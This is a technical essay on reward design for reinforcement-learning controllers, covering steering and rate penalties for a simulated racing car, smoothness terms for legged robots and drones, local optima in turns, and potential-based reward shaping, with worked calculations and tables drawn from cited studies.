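A larger penalty makes the controller gentler. If the sensor reading is off by 1, the input is off by 0.916 at ρ = 0.1 but by only 0.095 at ρ = 100. A low slope also tends to make a controller easier to verify, but recovery is slower, taking 24 steps instead of one. For large ρ, the slope K is roughly 1/√ρ, so halving it requires making ρ about four times as large.

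The effect of ρ also depends on the system. If the error doubles at each step without control, so that x′ = 2x + u, the best gain never falls below 1.5, however large ρ becomes, because a weaker controller would leave too much error to correct later. The penalty for failure has no upper limit in this problem. If a crash penalty limits it, a large enough input penalty can make it best to give up, as with the circling car.

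Unlike the worked example, the racing car's reward also has no counterpart to x², that is, no term for staying in the middle of the hallway. Every policy that never crashes collects the same survival reward, so the best of them is the one with the least discounted squared steering, whether the weight is 0.05 or 0.005. (This ignores the turns, where Ivanov and colleagues switched the penalty off.) The weight therefore does not set the trade-off between gentle steering and a safe distance from the wall that one might expect from the example. It still affects whether crashing can increase the return and how clearly the critic can distinguish good steering from bad.

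### What each form of penalty rewards

Designers mostly choose among four forms of penalty. The table shows each penalty, with a weight of 1, for three ways of steering over ten steps, starting from straight ahead: jumping to 10 degrees and holding there, sweeping to 10 degrees at one degree a step, and alternating between one degree right and one degree left.

| Penalty | Formula per step | Jump | Sweep | Tremor |
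|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared size | uₜ² | 1,000 | 385 | 10 |
| Absolute size | \|uₜ\| | 100 | 55 | 10 |
| Squared change | (uₜ − uₜ₋₁)² | 100 | 10 | 37 |
| Squared change of the change | (uₜ − 2uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂)² | 200 | 1 | 138 |

The tremor adds little to either size penalty. The squared size is lower for many small inputs than for one large input with the same total, whereas the absolute size is the same for 10 degrees in one step as for one degree in each of ten steps. The absolute size therefore models fuel use fairly well but is a poor way to get gentle steering.

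A penalty on the squared change in steering angle between time steps discourages jumps and tremor but not a held turn. A penalty on how much that change itself varies from step to step hardly discourages a steady sweep of the wheel, however fast, but penalises tremor by far the most heavily. Some designers penalise the absolute change instead of its square. A jump and a steady sweep of 10 degrees then receive the same total penalty, because the absolute changes add up to 10 degrees in both cases.

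*Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) compares the last two forms in the table with a third-order penalty on the jerk of the input. The policies were trained with PPO on four simulated tasks, and every penalty had a weight of 0.1. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the spread of the jerk fell from 6.8 without a penalty to 2.8, 1.7 and 1.4 as the order of the penalty rose. The average return also fell, from 1,052 to 990, 937 and 725. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey conclude that the third-order penalty offers the best trade-off.

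The comparison gives the third-order penalty an advantage, though. When an input alternates between 1 and −1, its squared change is 4, its squared change of the change is 16 and its squared jerk is 64. With equal weights, the third-order penalty therefore penalises tremor sixteen times as heavily as the first-order one. The study also measured smoothness by jerk, which is the quantity the third-order penalty reduces. A first-order penalty with a larger weight might have done as well. A loss of about 30% of the return in both HalfCheetah and Hopper is hard to call modest, although the third-order penalty had the highest return of the four in a lunar lander task.

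### The previous input

A rate penalty makes the reward depend on the previous action, which is not usually part of the observation. If the last steering angle was 10 degrees right, keeping it there incurs no penalty, while straightening the wheel incurs a penalty of 100 times the weight. If the wheel was already straight, these penalties are swapped. A policy and critic that receive only the distances to the walls cannot distinguish the two situations.

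The standard remedy is to add the previous input to the observation, as Seyde and colleagues did in 2021 for their experiments with rate penalties. A penalty on the second difference of the input needs the last two inputs, and Ahmed and colleagues supplied three for the jerk. For the racing car, adding the previous input would mean one more input to the network and one more variable for the verification software to track.

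In practice a policy can sometimes do without observing its previous input. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, trained a small drone with a rate penalty and found that adding this observation made tracking in simulation slightly worse. They suspect this is because the policy changes during training, which keeps shifting the observation's meaning. Their policy also runs 100 times a second, so successive observations are very similar, and a policy may keep its inputs steady just by responding gently to small differences.

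### Units and control frequency

A squared penalty scales with the square of the unit conversion factor, which is why the steering penalty differs so much between degrees and radians. Differences in scale also explain some odd-looking weights in published reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the squared joint acceleration of a legged robot a weight of −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the squared change in input a weight of −0.1, which is 400,000 times as large. But an acceleration of 200 radians per second squared subtracts 0.01 from the reward and a change of 0.3 in the input subtracts 0.009, so the two terms can matter about equally.

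The control frequency rescales a rate penalty less visibly. Suppose the racing car turns its wheel from 0 to 15 degrees in half a second. At ten decisions a second, it makes five changes of 3 degrees, and the squared changes add up to 45. At 20 decisions a second, it makes ten changes of 1.5 degrees, and the squared changes add up to 22.5. The number of survival rewards in that half-second also doubles, so the rate penalty for the same movement shrinks to a quarter relative to the survival reward. A penalty on the change of the change, which applies to this steady sweep only when it starts and stops, shrinks to an eighth. Multiplying every term by the step length, as mjlab does, does not change these ratios. A tremor that reverses at every decision still receives the same penalty per decision, so a higher frequency weakens the penalty on deliberate movements, relative to the survival reward,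 but not the penalty on jitter.

Designers often have other reasons to change the control frequency. Reda and colleagues found that the simulated Hopper and Walker2D learned best when the policy chose a new input at every environment step, while a humanoid learned best when the policy held each input for three or four steps. Designers who change the frequency should also adjust the rate penalty.

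### When doing nothing looks best

In the linear-quadratic example the controller always has a reason to act, because every error costs something straight away. Many tasks pay only at the end. Mountain Car is a standard exercise of this kind, in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, used it to test their verification software. The position p and velocity v change at each step according to

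p′ = p + v

v′ = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p)

with a throttle u between −1 and 1. The pull of the slope reaches 0.0025 and the engine gives at most 0.0015, so the car cannot simply drive up. It has to back up the opposite hill first and gather speed. Each step costs 0.1u², a penalty meant to prevent bang-bang control, and reaching the goal earns 100 points. An episode ends after 1,000 steps at the latest.

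A car that reaches the goal after 100 steps at full throttle scores 90, while one that never uses the throttle scores 0. An untrained agent that picks its throttle at random, evenly between −1 and 1, loses about 33 points over a full episode. Unless it reaches the goal in roughly one episode out of three, doing nothing has the higher average return. Until the car first reaches the goal, it receives only penalties, which shrink as the throttle approaches zero. Training therefore reduces the throttle, which makes the car even less likely to reach the goal. Doing nothing is a local optimum, since a slightly larger throttle increases the penalty and still doesn't get the car to the goal.

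The usual standard for solving the task is an average of 90 points. Meeting it is weak evidence of smooth control, because any policy that reaches the goal within 100 steps scores at least 90, even at full throttle throughout. Ivanov and colleagues proved that their network would score at least 90 from almost the whole range of starting positions. The proof failed at the far left of the range, and a simulation from there scored 88. The car in that simulation reached the goal and fell short of 90 only because its squared inputs added up to about 120, which takes at least 120 steps.

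In the 2021 study, Seyde and colleagues found the same problem in larger tasks. They made the rewards of several tasks sparse, so that the policy received none until it was performing fairly well, and added a penalty of half the average squared input. The Gaussian and bang-off-bang policies stopped moving and ended with returns of zero, while the bang-bang policies solved the tasks. Every action available to the bang-bang policies incurred the same penalty of 0.5, so they could not reduce it by using smaller inputs. Ahn and colleagues cite several earlier reports that a rate penalty can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

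A designer can avoid the trap by introducing the penalty late. Ahn and colleagues raise the weight of a smoothness term steadily from zero during training, so that the policy can first learn what earns a reward. Their term is part of the training loss, but the same schedule could work for an input penalty in the reward. With algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as TD3, the software would have to recompute the stored rewards as the weight changes. Reda and colleagues similarly suggest keeping torque limits generous while a simulated body learns to walk, then tightening them.

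*Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) keeps the penalty constant and changes the available inputs. The policy starts with only the minimum and maximum inputs, which forces it to explore, and gains intermediate values during training until it has nine. With squared-input penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, it clearly outperformed versions that kept two or nine values throughout. The larger penalty gave noticeably smoother control and had only a minor effect on the return excluding the penalty. Nooranbakht and colleagues later found that starting with few values matters more than the rule for adding them. When their method started with all nine, some training runs collapsed.

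### Penalties in legged robots and drones

A rate penalty in the reward is the usual way to get smooth control in walking robots, according to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026). The penalty weights vary widely. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (2026), Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues trained one policy for rough ground and another for flat ground. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) and *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) are both about four-legged robots.

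| Source | Effort | Change in input | Further smoothness terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuzawa and colleagues, rough ground | Torque near its limits, −0.01 | −0.01 | Change of the change, −0.1; joint acceleration, −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Matsuzawa and colleagues, flat ground | None near the limits | −0.015 | Change of the change, −0.5; joint acceleration, −5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Isaac Sim-to-Real* | Torque, −0.0005 | Absolute, −1.5 | Joint acceleration, −0.0002; joint velocity, −0.015 |
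| *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* | Squared torque, −3 × 10⁻⁶ | Squared, −0.1 | |
| *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* | None | Squared, −0.1 | Squared joint acceleration, −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Copying a weight from one row to another would be a mistake, because both the form of the penalty and the other rewards differ. For a change of 0.1 in a single input, the absolute penalty with a weight of −1.5 subtracts 0.15 points, while the squared penalty with a weight of −0.1 subtracts 0.001. The reward for following the commanded speed has a weight of 5 in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* and 1 or 2 for the Go2-W.

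None of these rewards directly penalises the size of the input. The policies for such robots usually output target joint angles, and the motors may need large torques to hold the robot up even when those angles are small, so the effort terms use torque.

Even torque penalties can fail to protect the hardware. With the manufacturer's controller, the Go2-W stopped after 1.4 kilometres because one hip motor had reached 86 °C. As the robot rolled, its legs slowly spread outwards, which concentrated the load on the hips. Matsuzawa and colleagues trained the flat-ground policy to lift the robot's feet about twice a second, and the robot then completed a 2.8-kilometre course six times without overheating. This policy was penalised more heavily for changes in the input than the rough-ground policy, yet it moved the legs far more. A smoothness penalty of this size evidently still allows rhythmic movement.

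Chen and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of penalty forms on real hardware, using a drone that follows a figure of eight at three speeds. The policy commands the total thrust and three rotation rates. They tuned each smoothness term separately. The table gives the drone's average distance from the intended path in centimetres.

| Smoothing method | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
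| Penalty on change in input | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Penalty on size of input | 4.4 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| Penalty on acceleration of the drone | 18.3 | 32.9 | failed |
| Penalty on jerk of the drone | 2.4 | 4.7 | failed |
| Penalty on snap (rate of change of jerk) | 2.6 | failed | failed |
| Hard limit on the input | 3.5 | 7.7 | 31.0 |
| Low-pass filter on the input | failed | failed | failed |

The rate penalty was best at every speed. The two penalties on the input itself were also the only reward terms that worked at the highest speed. Chen and colleagues used a smoothness reward of e⁻ᴬ, where A is the size of the change, rather than subtracting the penalty directly. This reward lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much reward even a very large jump can lose. They gave it a weight of 0.4 relative to the task reward. At 0.2, some of the fast flights failed, and above 0.4 the drone became too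 sluggish to follow the path well. The comparison is limited because Chen and colleagues flew only one of three trained policies and measured tracking, not wear or energy use.

Researchers disagree about how much rate penalties contribute. *GeCCo* (2025), which gives the squared change in input a weight of −0.3 on a legged robot, treats smoothing rewards as important for the move from simulation to hardware. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) manages without a rate penalty on several legged robots. Its reward has only four terms, for speed tracking, energy, collisions and hard footfalls, which the paper says is enough because its simulator was fitted closely to the real robots. If so, rate penalties elsewhere may partly be compensating for inaccurate simulators.

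In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) criticise smoothness terms in the reward as ad hoc, because the right weight depends heavily on the other terms, and say that such terms rarely work well enough. They left these terms out of their experiments, so they did not test this claim. The drone results contradict it for at least one machine, although finding the right weight took a grid search and repeated flights.

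## When the input penalty conflicts with turning

An input penalty is the same for a given steering angle δ whether the car is weaving down a straight hallway or turning to avoid a wall. Ivanov and colleagues switched it off in turns to avoid a local optimum. They do not describe the optimum, but a calculation with their numbers suggests what it was if δ is in degrees; in radians, the penalty would be too small to matter.

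### What a right-angle turn costs

At full lock the penalty of 11.25 points outweighs the 10 points for surviving the step. The two balance at about 14.1 degrees.

At 2.4 metres a second, full lock turns the car by (2.4/0.45) · tan 15° = 1.43 radians, or 82 degrees, each second. A 90-degree turn takes 11 steps, over which the input penalty would subtract 124 points. Steering more gently reduces the penalty only slightly if the car keeps to the middle of the hallway. The follow-up study, *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021), uses hallways 1.5 metres wide. There, a circular turn from the middle of one hallway to the middle of the next needs at least 13.8 degrees of steering to stay 30 centimetres away from the inner corner.

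Suppose the car is 2.4 metres from the far wall, the right place to begin a turn at full lock. It holds full lock for some number of steps and then drives straight. The table gives the discounted return at γ = 0.99, assuming that the car is a point and the next hallway is endless. The last column replaces the input penalty with a rate penalty of the same weight, 0.05 times the squared change in steering angle.

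| Steps at full lock | No penalty | Input penalty | Rate penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight into the wall) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | −17 | −17 |
| 5 | 25 | −30 | 3 |
| 7 | 44 | −32 | 23 |
| 9 | 109 | 12 | 88 |
| 10 | 203 | 95 | 181 |
| 11 (complete turn) | 1,000 | 882 | 979 |

Without the input penalty, more turning never lowers the return, because the car approaches the wall at a shallower angle and hits it later. With the penalty, five steps at full lock subtract 56 points before discounting and delay the crash by only two steps, which adds about 20 points. They would have to delay it by six steps to offset the penalty. The car gets a higher return than driving straight into the wall only if it holds full lock for at least nine of the eleven steps.

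Small steering angles do not help either. Holding a small angle of δ degrees all the way to the wall loses about 0.5δ² points, while the longer path adds only about 0.15δ² on average. Driving straight into the wall is therefore a local optimum, even though a complete turn would earn 877 points more. Random exploration could find the turn, but it seldom produces nine steps of nearly full lock in the same direction.

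A shorter horizon leaves much less to gain from turning. At γ = 0.9, driving into the wall returns 30 points, while a complete turn at full lock returns only 23. A gentler turn with 12 degrees of steering is still better than crashing. It brings the car round in 14 steps, about 30 centimetres from the far wall, and returns about 44 points. Without the input penalty, either turn returns 100 points.

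Ruling out negative rewards, as Farama does in its documentation for the driving simulator highway-env, does not remove the local optimum. Raising the racing car's survival reward from 10 to 12 would make every step positive, even with the steering at full lock. But driving into the wall would then return 24 points, while five steps of turning would return −7, so the half-learned turn would still score lower. The survival reward would have to be about 30 before those five steps returned more than driving into the wall.

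### Switching the penalty off in turns

The exemption removes the dip in the table, but the software that computes the reward needs the locations of the turns. These are easy to get in a simulator, which has the car's exact position, and the finished policy does not need them. During training, however, the critic has to predict the reward from the lidar scan. According to the 2021 study, a scan taken before a sharp turn can look just like one from a straight hallway if the corner is beyond the lidar's range. If the exemption begins in such a place, the scan does not show whether the penalty applies, so the critic learns to predict a value between the reward with the penalty and the reward without it.

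The reward also jumps at the border of the turn. At full lock, it rises from −1.25 to 10 as the car enters the exempt area and drops again as it leaves. A policy can earn more by delaying its steering until the border and straightening before the exit, even when steering earlier and more gently would leave more room for error. Reducing the penalty weight gradually over the last metre before the turn would weaken this incentive.

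The reward does not penalize steering inside the turn, so a car that swings between full left and full right earns the same 10 points a step as one that holds a steady angle. Yet smooth steering would help verification most in the turn. In the 2021 study, checking one small set of starting positions took about 12 hours on average for a 120-degree turn and 6 to 7 hours for a 90-degree turn. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the larger open space and partly to the more drastic steering that the sharper turn requires of a network that is sensitive to small changes in its input.

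The exemption has one safety advantage, which is that it removes an incentive to drive close to the walls. A squared penalty on steering encourages the car to widen its turn by starting near the outer wall, cutting in towards the inner corner and drifting out again. If the car may come within 30 centimetres of each wall, it can make the turn with 7.6 degrees of steering. This takes twice as many steps as the gentlest turn from middle to middle but incurs 64 points in penalties instead of 114, and it uses up the entire safety margin in three places.

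For the follow-up study, Ivanov and colleagues went further and wrote a different reward for each part of the turn.

| Part of the track | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Before the turn | 5, minus a penalty on squared steering, minus a penalty on distance from the middle |
| During the turn | 5, minus 3 times the angle that the car still has to turn |
| After the turn | 5, plus 10 times the distance covered, minus a penalty on distance from the middle |
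| Crash | −100 |

The middle term directly addresses the local optimum. If the angle is in radians, the reward rises from 0.3 at the start of a 90-degree turn to 5 at the end, so every degree of turning immediately increases the reward, even if the car later crashes. On a 120-degree turn, the reward starts at −1.3 and becomes positive after about 25 degrees.

The steering penalty had a weight of 0.05 for the 120-degree turn and zero for the 90-degree turn with lidar. The controller for the 90-degree turn also drove the straight segments. Ivanov and colleagues verified this car on any sequence of straights and turns, so a policy can pass verification without being trained with a steering penalty. The penalty on distance from the middle may have discouraged some of the weaving, since a car that weaves also leaves the middle.

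The result depended on more than the reward. The car had separate networks for the two kinds of turn and further networks to recognise the type of segment. Ivanov and colleagues needed three or four attempts with different reward functions before verification succeeded. A single network trained on a whole track with several kinds of turn never completed a lap safely, even with 256 neurons per layer. The team did not test which change was responsible, but they report that training on short segments was less likely to get stuck.

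### Penalising changes in steering

A rate penalty does not require a map of the turns. In the first table, it takes only 21 points from a complete turn at full lock, because the steering changes twice. The dip remains but is much shallower, and turning for as few as six steps scores better than driving into the wall. If the car reaches full lock in three steps of 5 degrees, the penalty for turning the wheel falls from 11.25 to 3.75, and the dip nearly vanishes.

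Rate penalties have had mixed results on cars. Merton, Delamore and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following*, trained a policy with SAC to steer a simulated student racing car at a constant 4 metres a second between two rows of cones. The basic reward was 1 point for each step on the track. A second version added 1 divided by the change in steering angle, up to a cap, so that smaller changes earned more. With the second version, training took 528 episodes instead of 362 to reach five complete laps in a row, and the car's path looked no smoother.

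Merton and colleagues blame the policy's lack of memory, since it saw the positions of six cones but not its previous steering angle. Chen and colleagues' drone managed without its previous input, but it chose a new one 100 times a second, whereas the car did so ten times a second and travelled 40 centimetres in between. The form of the reward is probably also at fault, because it gives the weakest incentive to reduce violent movements, which the designer most wants to remove. Halving a change of 1 unit adds 1 point, while halving a change of 0.01 adds 100 unless the reward reaches its cap.

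Steiner, van der Spuy and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods*, avoided both problems on a one-tenth-scale car. Their policy observes the current steering angle and speed as well as ten lidar distances. The reward for each step is

R = progress × (1 − 0.7·O − 0.3·S) − C

where O rises towards 1 as the car comes within half a metre of an obstacle, S rises towards 1 when the steering changes by more than a threshold, and C is 25 for a collision and otherwise 0. Multiplying instead of subtracting limits what the steering can cost. The sharpest movement takes away 30% of the progress reward, and even with both penalties at their maximum a car moving forward does not lose points. On the F1/10 car, full lock takes away 112% of the survival reward.

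Steiner and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing that larger steering changes caused unstable driving and frequent crashes, especially on the real car. They did not measure performance without the steering term, so its contribution to the final result is uncertain. The finished car overtook opponents in 87% of its real-world attempts, compared with 56% for a version trained without opponents, but both learned from this kind of reward.

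In video-game racing, *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) penalizes both the absolute change in steering and inconsistent steering over a short period. The policy outputs a change in steering angle of up to 3 degrees either way, instead of the angle itself. Moving from straight ahead to 15 degrees would take at least five decisions, so the policy has to begin a turn earlier than one that sets the angle directly.

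### Paying for the steering that the bend needs

Another remedy still penalises the size of the steering input, but measures it from the angle the bend requires instead of from zero. On the F1/10 car, a bend of radius R requires a steering angle of about δ* = arctan(0.45/R), so the penalty is proportional to (δ − δ*)². On a straight, δ* is zero and the penalty is unchanged. In a bend that requires full lock, turning correctly incurs no penalty, while going straight on loses 11.25 points a step, which reverses the incentive that caused the local optimum. If δ* changes gradually along the track, the reward has no jumps.

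Two recent racing studies use this idea for a related quantity. Both train a policy to adjust pure pursuit, a classical controller that steers towards a point on the planned path some distance ahead. A long lookahead distance gives calm steering on straights but makes the car cut corners. In *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing* (2026), the target for the lookahead distance is

L* = 0.50 + 0.28v − 3.5κ

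kept between 0.35 and 4, where v is the speed and κ the sharpest curvature ahead. At 5 metres a second this gives 1.9 metres on a straight and 1.2 metres before a bend with a radius of 5 metres. The reward subtracts 3 times the deviation from the target and 0.4 times the change since the last step. It also pays a bonus of 1.5, in bends only, when the lookahead is short enough for the speed.

The designer has to know a good target beforehand. A wrong target penalises correct behaviour, and a target computed from the middle of the track discourages every other line. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses a similar target but describes it only as a signal to stabilise training. The policy does not need the formula on the track, and progress and speed rewards allow it to depart from the target where this increases the total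 reward. When safety matters more than speed, keeping close to a known line may be an advantage.

### Phasing the penalty in

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged in its final form and introduce the penalty gradually. Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues did this in 2019 for the four-legged robot ANYmal. They multiplied the penalty terms, but not the main task terms, by a factor k between 0 and 1 and updated it during training by

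k ← kᵈ

with an exponent d slightly below 1, which moves k towards 1. Starting from 0.3 with d = 0.997, for example, k reaches 0.55 after 230 updates and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot could learn to move while movement was cheap and refine its gait as the penalties grew. Ahn and colleagues' rising smoothness weight follows the same principle.

For the racing car, the calculation for small steering angles gives a starting weight below about 0.015, less than a third of the final 0.05. Below this value, turning slightly towards the new hallway increases the return from the outset. Once the car can complete the turn, the full penalty no longer keeps it from turning, because at γ = 0.99 completing the turn returns 882 points, while hitting the wall returns 5.

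Phasing in the penalty helps only when crashing is a local optimum. If the final penalty is heavy enough, crashing earns a higher return than any turn, and a policy that had learned to turn could unlearn it as the weight rose. A designer can check which case applies by comparing returns under the final weights, but the comparison should include gentle turns as well as sharp ones. At γ = 0.9, comparing the crash with only the full-lock turn would wrongly suggest that crashing is best.

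The method's advantage over the exemption is that it trains the policy to steer no more than necessary in turns as well as on straights. But it also brings back the incentive to cut corners, and the designer has to choose a schedule. If the weight rises before the car has learned to turn, the penalty keeps it from learning, as before. Tying the increase to the proportion of turns completed would be safer than tying it to the number of training steps.

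### What racing rewards do to the line through a bend

Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, compared several rewards on a simulated one-tenth-scale car. A conventional path follower steered along a planned line, and a network trained with TD3 could add a correction to avoid obstacles. Every version earned 1 point for completing a lap and lost 1 for crashing. The versions differed in the reward for each step:

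- The distance reward paid for progress along a reference line.
- The heading reward paid for speed in the direction of the line and subtracted a penalty for distance from it.
- The steering reward subtracted 0.01 times the absolute steering angle, as a fraction of its maximum.

The reference line was either the centre of the track or a planned line of minimum curvature. Evans and colleagues ran each trained car for 1,000 laps with random obstacles.

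| Reward for each step | Lap time, clear track (s) | Lap time, obstacles (s) | Laps completed, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.1 | 99.8% |
| Distance, centre line | 8.5 | 10.0 | 95.8% |
| Distance, minimum curvature | 9.6 | 9.9 | 98.3% |
| Heading, centre line | 9.5 | 9.4 | 99.9% |
| Heading, minimum curvature | 8.5 | 8.8 | 94.3% |
| Steering | 9.8 | 10.2 | 97.0% |

Evans and colleagues favour the heading reward with the minimum-curvature line because it gave the fastest laps. A designer who puts safety first would choose the centre line, which was 0.6 seconds slower with obstacles but failed on only 1 lap in 1,000, compared with 57 in 1,000 for the minimum-curvature line. The completion rates are precise for these networks, but another training run with the same reward might give a different ranking. All the comparisons also come from one track.

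The steering reward was supposed to produce a path of minimum curvature. Instead, the car stayed in the middle of the track and took a long path round the corners, and it was the slowest of the five cars with a reward for each step. This may be because the reward penalised the absolute steering angle. At a constant speed, a turn with half the steering angle takes about twice as many steps, so the absolute angles have nearly the same total. For a 90-degree turn by the F1/10 car, the total is about 166 degrees on the gentlest line from middle to middle and 168 on the wide line. An absolute penalty therefore discourages weaving but hardly affects the choice of line. A squared penalty would have favoured the wider turn.

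Lelkó and Németh (2024), in *Optimal Motion Design for Autonomous Vehicles With Learning Aided Robust Control*, used a squared penalty and varied its weight. Their policy, trained with PPO, sets both the steering angle and the target speed of a simulated small-scale car. The reward for each step is

r = progress − A · (distance from centre line)² − B · δ²

| A | B | Largest distance from centre line (m) | Lap time (s) |
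|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.75 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 | 12.85 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.26 | 13.55 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.29 | 13.55 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 13.4 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 14.6 |

With a small A, the car cut corners aggressively because the progress reward dominated. A large A kept it near the centre line but made the steering swing rapidly and widely, which could make a real car unstable. The input penalty removed these swings and kept the steering close to zero where the track did not require a turn. It did little to keep the car in the middle, as the row with A = 0 shows. Both penalties together gave the most accurate path, but the lap took 17% longer than with almost no penalty.

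Lelkó and Németh also warn that standing still becomes the best policy once the penalties outweigh the progress reward. Their episodes do not end when the car leaves the track, so the car cannot avoid further penalties by doing so.

These experiments link some common faults to particular reward terms. Weaving on straights can result from a strong penalty on distance from the centre line, or from having no steering term. Merton and colleagues' final SAC policy, trained only with a survival reward, had an average steering acceleration of 57 degrees per second squared, compared with 4.4 for a conventional controller on the same track. Progress rewards cause cut corners and wide exits, and a squared input penalty that still applies in bends adds to both faults. The Gran Turismo reward counters these faults with a penalty for time spent with at least three tyres off the track, multiplied by the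 car's speed.

Late braking is harder to trace to a cause, because the F1/10 car and Merton and colleagues' car drive at a constant speed, and the network in Evans and colleagues' study corrects only the steering. In principle, a progress reward with a low discount factor should cause late braking, because braking reduces progress immediately, while the crash it prevents is several steps away.

Some behaviour that looks like a fault follows from the reward. *Race to Recovery* (2026) rewards progress along the track and penalises leaving it. On a slippery surface, the policy learned to drift, which is the fastest way through a corner on that surface. Drifting would be a serious problem for a controller that has to pass verification, because the model of the F1/10 car assumes that the car never slides sideways.

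A policy can also fail in a bend for reasons other than the reward. When Merton and colleagues tested their SAC policy on the same track in the opposite direction, about half of the runs ended at one left turn that was tighter than any left turn in training. The runs that got past it completed the lap. Adding tighter left turns to the training track might have helped, but changing the steering penalty probably would not have.

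## Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Progress rewards speed up training, but they also change the line a racing car takes through a bend. Sometimes the designer is satisfied with the task reward and only wants the agent to learn faster. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add guidance that provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

Careless guidance changes the best policy. Klassen (2016) presents the theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with the example of a cyclist who loses a point at every step and receives 100 points at the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding forward and back gains a point every two steps. Without discounting, a cyclist who does this for long enough earns more points than one who rides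 to the goal. Subtracting 3 points for each step back removes this gain, and the theorem generalises the fix.

### The theorem and its proof

Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. It can be any bounded function, though it usually expresses how promising the designer thinks the state is. For a move from s to s′, add the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that the task with this extra reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the task without it.

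To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards over n steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times multiplied by γ, so it cancels. The same happens to every state between the first and the last. What remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends, the first part shrinks to zero because γ is below 1. The second part depends only on where the system started, which the policy cannot influence. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. This also preserves the ranking of imperfect policies, since one that was 5 points short of the best is still 5 points short.

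The cancellation happens on every path, whatever the policy can observe. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) points out that the guarantee therefore also holds for policies with limited observations. For example, a simulator can compute the racing car's potential from its exact position even though the network receives only lidar distances.

### Progress along a track as the potential

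Let the potential be the distance x, in metres, that the racing car has covered along the hallway since the start. At top speed it covers 0.24 metres a step, so with γ = 0.99 the shaping reward for a step is

0.99 · (x + 0.24) − x = 0.2376 − 0.01x

The first step gives 0.24 points and a step at the 10-metre mark gives 0.14. Beyond about 24 metres the reward is negative, even though the car is still moving forward. The table compares the discounted totals with those of a plain progress bonus of 1 point per metre. The totals are for a car that drives at top speed from the start, under a policy that could also stop it.

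| Behaviour | Plain progress bonus | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on for ever | 24 | 0 |
| Crash on the 20th step | 4.2 | 0 |
| Park after ten steps | 2.3 | 0 |

The car that crashes has a potential of 4.56 just before the crash and zero afterwards, so the last step cancels all the guidance reward it has earned. The parked car loses 0.024 points a step while it stands still, which adds up to the guidance reward it earned on the way. Potential-based guidance therefore cannot stop a car from parking to collect its survival reward. If the designer wants the car to move, the reward has to favor moving, and a plain progress bonus does this by changing the task.

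Shaping also leaves the local optimum in the right-angle turn in place, at least in the exact returns. It would change every return in that table by the same amount, so five steps at full lock would still score 35 points less than driving straight into the wall.

On a closed circuit, a potential that measures only the position within the lap falls by a whole lap's length at the start line. The designer can avoid this by also counting completed laps. The potential has to be a function of the state, so the state from which the simulator computes it must include the lap count.

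### Where an episode ends

When an episode ends after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer vanishes by itself. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the harm this can do with an example of two goals. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the goal with no reward looks better for any γ above about 0.1.

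Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero fixes this. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had once suggested, is not enough, because the potential of the state before that step then remains in the sum. If a crash state kept its potential of x, the racing car would get more reward for crashing further down the hallway.

Papers differ on which potential to use when an episode ends at a time limit. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential there because the state is not terminal. They accept the resulting error, which after their limit of 324 steps is at most γ³²⁴, or about 4%, of the largest potential.

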